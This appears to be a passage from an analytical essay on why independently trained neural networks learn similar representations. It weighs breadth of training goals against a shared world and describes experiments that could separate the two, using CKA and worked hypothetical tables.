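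In another experiment, they trained one agent to bring a car to certain positions and another to bring it to certain speeds. The models recovered from the two agents were nearly identical. This is good evidence that agents with different goals can learn the same facts about a shared environment. But the method recovers each model from an agent's estimates and doesn't compare the agents' activations. As with the bets in Nayebi's proof, two agents' estimates could imply the same model even if the agents represent it very differently.

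## Whether the remaining similarity can be credited to breadth of goals

Networks in artificial worlds became more alike when they learned more tasks, and networks trained on artificial languages became less alike when the languages shared fewer rules. Breadth of goals and a common world both seem to matter, so the question is how much of the remaining similarity each explains.

Crediting the similarity to breadth of goals can mean two things. The first is that networks trained in the same world encode more of what it contains when their goals are broader, and resemble each other for that reason. Breadth is then a cause of the similarity, but it acts through the shared world. The second is that broader goals make networks alike whether or not they share a world. The multitask scaling hypothesis fits both claims because it is stated only in terms of how many tasks a representation must serve.

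If broad goals make networks alike only when the networks learn about the same world, two very general future networks could still represent things differently after learning about different parts of it. If broad goals are enough on their own, we could predict that two networks are similar just from knowing that both are general.

### Breadth acting through the world

Statisticians call a variable through which one thing affects another a mediator. For instance, exercise may prevent heart attacks by lowering blood pressure, which would make blood pressure a mediator. To find out whether exercise also helps in other ways, researchers would compare people who exercise with people who don't but whose blood pressure is equally low.

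Here the proposed cause is breadth of goals, the outcome is similarity, and the mediator is what the networks encode about their common world. Write S(narrow, little) for the similarity of two networks that have narrow goals and encode little, and S(broad, much) for two that have broad goals and encode much. The difference between these scores is the sum of two parts:

part that acts through the content = S(narrow, much) − S(narrow, little)

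part that acts in other ways = S(broad, much) − S(narrow, much)

Both parts involve S(narrow, much), the similarity of networks that have narrow goals but encode as much as networks with broad ones. Researchers can produce such networks by training on a single task with full coverage. In the earlier example of a room with four readings, encoding all four readings instead of one random direction raised the average CKA from 0.25 to 1, no matter how many tasks required the readings, so the content accounts for the whole rise.

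The claim that broader goals make networks more alike by making them encode more of the world is testable. It would fail if networks with broader goals encoded more of the world but became no more alike, or if broader goals increased similarity just as much in networks that encoded no more of it.

How to interpret this result, however, depends on what counts as the content a network encodes. Nearly all of Park's one-task networks already represented the cities' coordinates, yet a second task made the networks much more alike. If content means whatever a linear function can recover from the activations, it hardly changed, and almost the whole rise in similarity must have other causes. If content includes how prominent the map of the cities is among everything else in the activations, it did change and could explain the whole rise. Under either definition, all the networks learned the same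 map, so the experiment is no evidence that breadth of goals makes networks alike without a common world.

### Breadth without a common world

To test whether broad goals make networks alike only when the networks share a world, researchers would have to give them the same goals in different worlds. This is difficult because tasks depend on the world they are about. Park's study defines a world as a set of entities with hidden attributes, such as cities with coordinates, and a task as a function that takes the attributes of some entities and returns an answer, so there can be no distance task without positions. There is also no obvious way to tell whether seven tasks about cities, given to one network, are as broad as seven tasks about permutations, given to another.

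Researchers could instead keep the same seven functions and give one network the scrambled map suggested earlier, but they would then have to decide which cities to compare. Cities with the same label have unrelated positions in the two maps, so comparing them is much like using a shuffled baseline and will probably give a low score, however broad the goals are. If they compare cities with the same coordinates, both networks have learned the same map.

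A more modest claim is that breadth might give representations a common format, whatever they are about. Vafidis and colleagues proved that separate variables end up at right angles when there are many more random tasks than variables, and their proof does not depend on what the variables stand for. Suppose one network learns about rooms and another about fruit whose ripeness, size, colour and firmness vary independently. If both networks store their four variables at right angles and equal scale, and a researcher pairs hot rooms with ripe fruit, bright rooms with large fruit and so on, the CKA is 1.

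Even this similarity depends on rooms and fruit both varying in four independent ways. If the fruit varied in six, no pairing could raise the CKA above 4/√(4 × 6), or 0.82. The two worlds need a common structure, even if their subjects differ. Breadth might therefore influence how networks store their variables, but it is hard to describe a case in which it would align networks whose worlds have no common structure.

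### Do goals create the similarity or select it?

The main argument for breadth is that a common world is not enough to make networks represent it alike. Networks that each learned a single task about permutations had an average CKA of only 0.09, although every permutation had the same properties for all of them. Nayebi points out that no theorem can guarantee that an agent will keep distinctions irrelevant to its goals. A network with narrow goals may therefore ignore most of the structure in its world.

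*Contravariance Theory* considers a simpler explanation, that two systems match because their tasks happen to require some of the same variables, which a flexible linear map would find in both. The paper argues that this does not explain why the matching part is large, why it appears in the same order through the layers, or why it grows with performance. It attributes these findings to the difficulty of the tasks. This is a good argument that demanding goals produce the similarity, but the paper's theorems cover only networks that solve the same task.

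Broad goals can also make networks differ. Shang and colleagues divided the representations of their vision and language models into a component that aligned between models and one that did not. They interpret the second component as abilities specific to particular models, such as DINO's encoding of fine visual detail. If that is right, giving two networks more goals will make them more alike only when the new goals draw on the same information.

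Defenders of the common-world account can reply that one demanding goal may make networks as similar as many goals would. Huang and colleagues made their pulse-comparison task harder by lengthening the delay between the pulses, without adding a task or input. The networks' activity over time became more alike, though the study found no consistent pattern for their representations. In Nayebi's proof, goals require an accurate model of the environment when they cover many attempts at an action, but not when they cover only one.

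A large number of goals is not always enough either. Nayebi constructs two environments where the best even-odds bet is the same on every possible test, although some of the probabilities differ. Suppose, for example, that a door opens 60 per cent of the time in one building and 90 per cent in another. An agent that only has to bet on whether the door will open should bet on it opening in both buildings. Adding more bets of this kind would not require the agent to know the difference.

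If the agent had a different kind of goal, one that required it to choose between betting on the door and entering a lottery with known odds, its choices over many lotteries would reveal the probability. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and perfect choices, the typical error in the estimate is at most 0.05.

Goals also cannot teach a network regularities that its data lack. If dogs and leashes don't go together in the data, no objective will teach the network that they do. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* cites mathematical results in which a single objective, with or without labels, is enough for representations to converge at its best solution, provided the process that generates the data meets certain conditions.

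But a goal that only selects which of the world's regularities a network learns is still a cause of what it learns. If networks ignore a regularity under narrow goals and learn it under broad ones, broadening the goals changed the outcome. The selection argument therefore counts against crediting breadth instead of the world, but breadth could still contribute to the similarity by affecting which regularities networks learn.

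### Simplicity, size and common choices

Some similarity may have little to do with either breadth of goals or the world. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* describes a simplified case in which the units compute random features of the input. Each unit gives a rough estimate of how similar two inputs are. In a very wide network, the law of large numbers makes the average of these estimates nearly the same whichever random features the network has, so two such networks have similar representations even without any goals.

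Huang and colleagues found that larger trained recurrent networks were more alike in both activity and connections, once they controlled for how strongly training reshaped the networks' features. Penalties that favoured fewer or simpler connections had the same effect. None of these changes altered the tasks or the world. As with the longer delay, the results for representations did not follow the same pattern.

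The argument that demanding tasks make networks similar also relies partly on simplicity, because one of the theorems in *Contravariance Theory* applies only to networks without redundant units. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* suggests that a task may allow many representations and that networks may learn similar ones because they share a bias toward simplicity.

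The choices researchers share are harder to rule out as a cause. *Convergence Without Understanding* compared language models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found an average CKA of 0.864 before training and 0.612 after. The paper attributes part of the similarity between trained models to their related architectures. Large activations that appear only during training might explain some of the drop, as they did for Qwen2 and FLAN-T5.

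The same study found that the trained models were most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. If competence at many tasks were the main cause of similarity, we would expect the models to be most alike on the problems they could solve.

The order of training can matter too. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) gave the two networks in each of 20 pairs different training histories, then trained them all in the same way for 10,000 updates. The two groups then averaged 98.6 and 98.5 per cent accuracy, but a score for the internal differences left by their histories still averaged 0.15 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.14 to 0.16). Networks can therefore perform equally well without encoding the same things, and a common order of training could make them more alike than their goals require.

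Developers also tend to aim for good results on the same benchmarks. Two published networks with different objectives may both be widely used because they do well on those benchmarks. Their similarity would then partly reflect common goals that are missing from any description of their training.

### Why subtraction fails

Subtracting one score from another can isolate a cause's effect only if that effect doesn't depend on the other causes. The invented scores below illustrate a case where it does. Suppose, for this example, that researchers have agreed on a way to pair test inputs from unrelated worlds.

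| | Unrelated worlds | Same world |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow goals | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Broad goals | 0.10 | 0.85 |

Similarity rises by 0.80 from narrow goals in unrelated worlds to broad goals in the same world. If a researcher broadens the goals first and then makes the worlds the same, breadth gets credit for 0.05 of that rise and the world for 0.75. The opposite order is equally correct, and it credits breadth with 0.60 and the world with 0.20.

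The results differ because the causes interact. Broadening the goals adds 0.05 by itself, and giving the networks a common world adds 0.20 by itself. Making both changes adds 0.80, which is 0.55 more than the sum of their separate effects. Averaging the two orders would credit 0.325 to breadth and 0.475 to the common world, but splitting the 0.55 equally is only a convention.

The table supports the claim that the effect of broad goals on similarity depends on the networks sharing a world. If broad goals worked equally well without a common world, they would also raise the scores for unrelated worlds by 0.60, from 0.05 to 0.65. If a common world were enough on its own, networks with narrow goals in the same world would score about 0.85.

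Simpler subtractions have the same weakness. In the earlier example, sharing training photographs added 0.06 to the similarity between two image classifiers, but it might add more or less for networks with different objectives.

How credit is divided can also depend on the similarity measure. *From Plato to Aristotle* analyses a small theoretical model in which two learners have different contrastive objectives but learn about the same relations. With enough data, their representations put all the distances between inputs in the same order, but the distances themselves differ. RSA, which uses only the order, would show no effect of the objective, while CKA would show one. Real networks may not follow this pattern, because several predictions from the paper's theoretical models failed in trained networks that did not meet the models' assumptions.

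Shang and colleagues found a similar split when they trained existing models further. Ordinary further training preserved the match between models in the positions of individual items but reduced the match in the directions between items. Training a model to copy the relations in another model did the opposite. If a study used only one of these measures, its conclusion about the objective would depend on which one it used.

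### Contrasts that could settle the question

A useful experiment would compare networks trained on many tasks with networks trained on one task of equal coverage. In the world of cities, one network could learn to report a city's two coordinates and another its distances from three fixed landmarks. Either task determines every city's location. If these two networks were as alike as networks that had each learned several different tasks, the number of tasks would add no similarity beyond what coverage provides.

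The closest evidence favours breadth, because Park's networks trained only on distance were the least like the others, even though that task had full coverage. But distance may be an unusual task, and the networks trained on two tasks also had more varied training questions.

A second experiment would give networks broad goals in unrelated worlds. Researchers could start with two copies of the map and move a growing share of the cities in one copy to random new positions. At each step they would train some networks on one task and others on seven, then compare the networks' representations of the cities, matched by label. If the seven-task networks' advantage in similarity disappeared as the maps became unrelated, breadth would increase similarity only through what the worlds have in common. Any advantage that remained could come from a common format for representing cities.

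Networks trained on different goals should also be trained on data that match as closely as possible. This is straightforward for pictures, since each picture can have several labels. It is harder when each example belongs to one task, because adding tasks changes either the total number of examples or the number per task. Researchers could run the experiment twice, once with the total fixed and once with the number per task fixed. If similarity rose both times, neither extra training nor fewer examples per task could explain it.

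Each comparison also needs repeated training runs, because a single pair of networks might agree or disagree by chance. *From Plato to Aristotle* counts agreement between two training conditions as reliable only if it recurs in a large enough share of independent runs.

The table shows how far existing studies supply these contrasts.

| Studies | Narrow and broad goals in one world | Many tasks and one task of equal coverage | Broad goals in unrelated worlds | Matched data, different goals |
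|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate samples and languages | No | No | No | No |
| Images and text | No | No | No | No |
| Training diet and brains | Partly: narrow pictures also narrow the goals | No | Partly: satellite and cell images, but compared only with brains | Partly: a few studies changed the objective and kept the pictures |
| Vision models | Partly: the kind of task varies, but not the number | No | No | Yes: single-task networks trained on the same indoor pictures |
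| Artificial worlds | Yes | Partly: the distance task | No | Partly: equal totals, but more varied examples with more tasks |
| Artificial languages | No | No | Partly: fewer common rules, with the same objective | No |

The studies of separate samples, and of images and text, have no "yes" in the table because they address an earlier question, whether similarity remains without common examples. They show that it does, but they were not designed to vary the breadth of goals. The experiments with artificial languages complement those with artificial worlds, since the first group varied the common structure and the second varied the tasks. An experiment that varied both would fill in all four cells of the two-by-two table.

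### Why language models offer no narrow control

Language models provide much of the evidence for convergence, but models trained on general text all have broad goals. Park calls modern foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other applications are built, "an extreme form of multi-task training". Comparing language models trained this way with one another cannot show how narrow goals would have affected their similarity.

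Training a narrow language model for comparison is difficult because its breadth depends on its training text. A model that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) always has the same objective, so only the text can change the variety of things it has to predict. *From Plato to Aristotle* describes the conditions under which a network learns by the distribution of its data, the number of training examples, the class of models it belongs to, its objective and its training procedure. These conditions do not include breadth of goals.

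Narrowing a model's goals also changes its data. A model trained only on weather reports has fewer kinds of prediction to make, but it also learns about a much smaller part of the world. If two such models were less alike than two general ones, either difference could be the reason. Giving both models weather reports from the same region would not solve this, because they would still lack the general models' information about everything else.

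Researchers could partly separate the effects of data and goals by letting a model read general text but training it only on its errors in predicting certain words. If they counted only place names, for example, the model would receive the same input as a general model but have fewer answers to learn. The task might still be broad, because predicting the name after "She was born in" can require knowledge of history, language and family relationships. Counting only punctuation would probably narrow the goals more, though punctuation also depends on grammar and meaning.

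Fine-tuning a general model on one narrow task would not provide a proper control either, because the model would start with representations learned from broad goals. The experiment with 20 pairs of networks shows that traces of earlier training can survive thousands of updates, so a narrow control has to be trained on narrow goals from the start.
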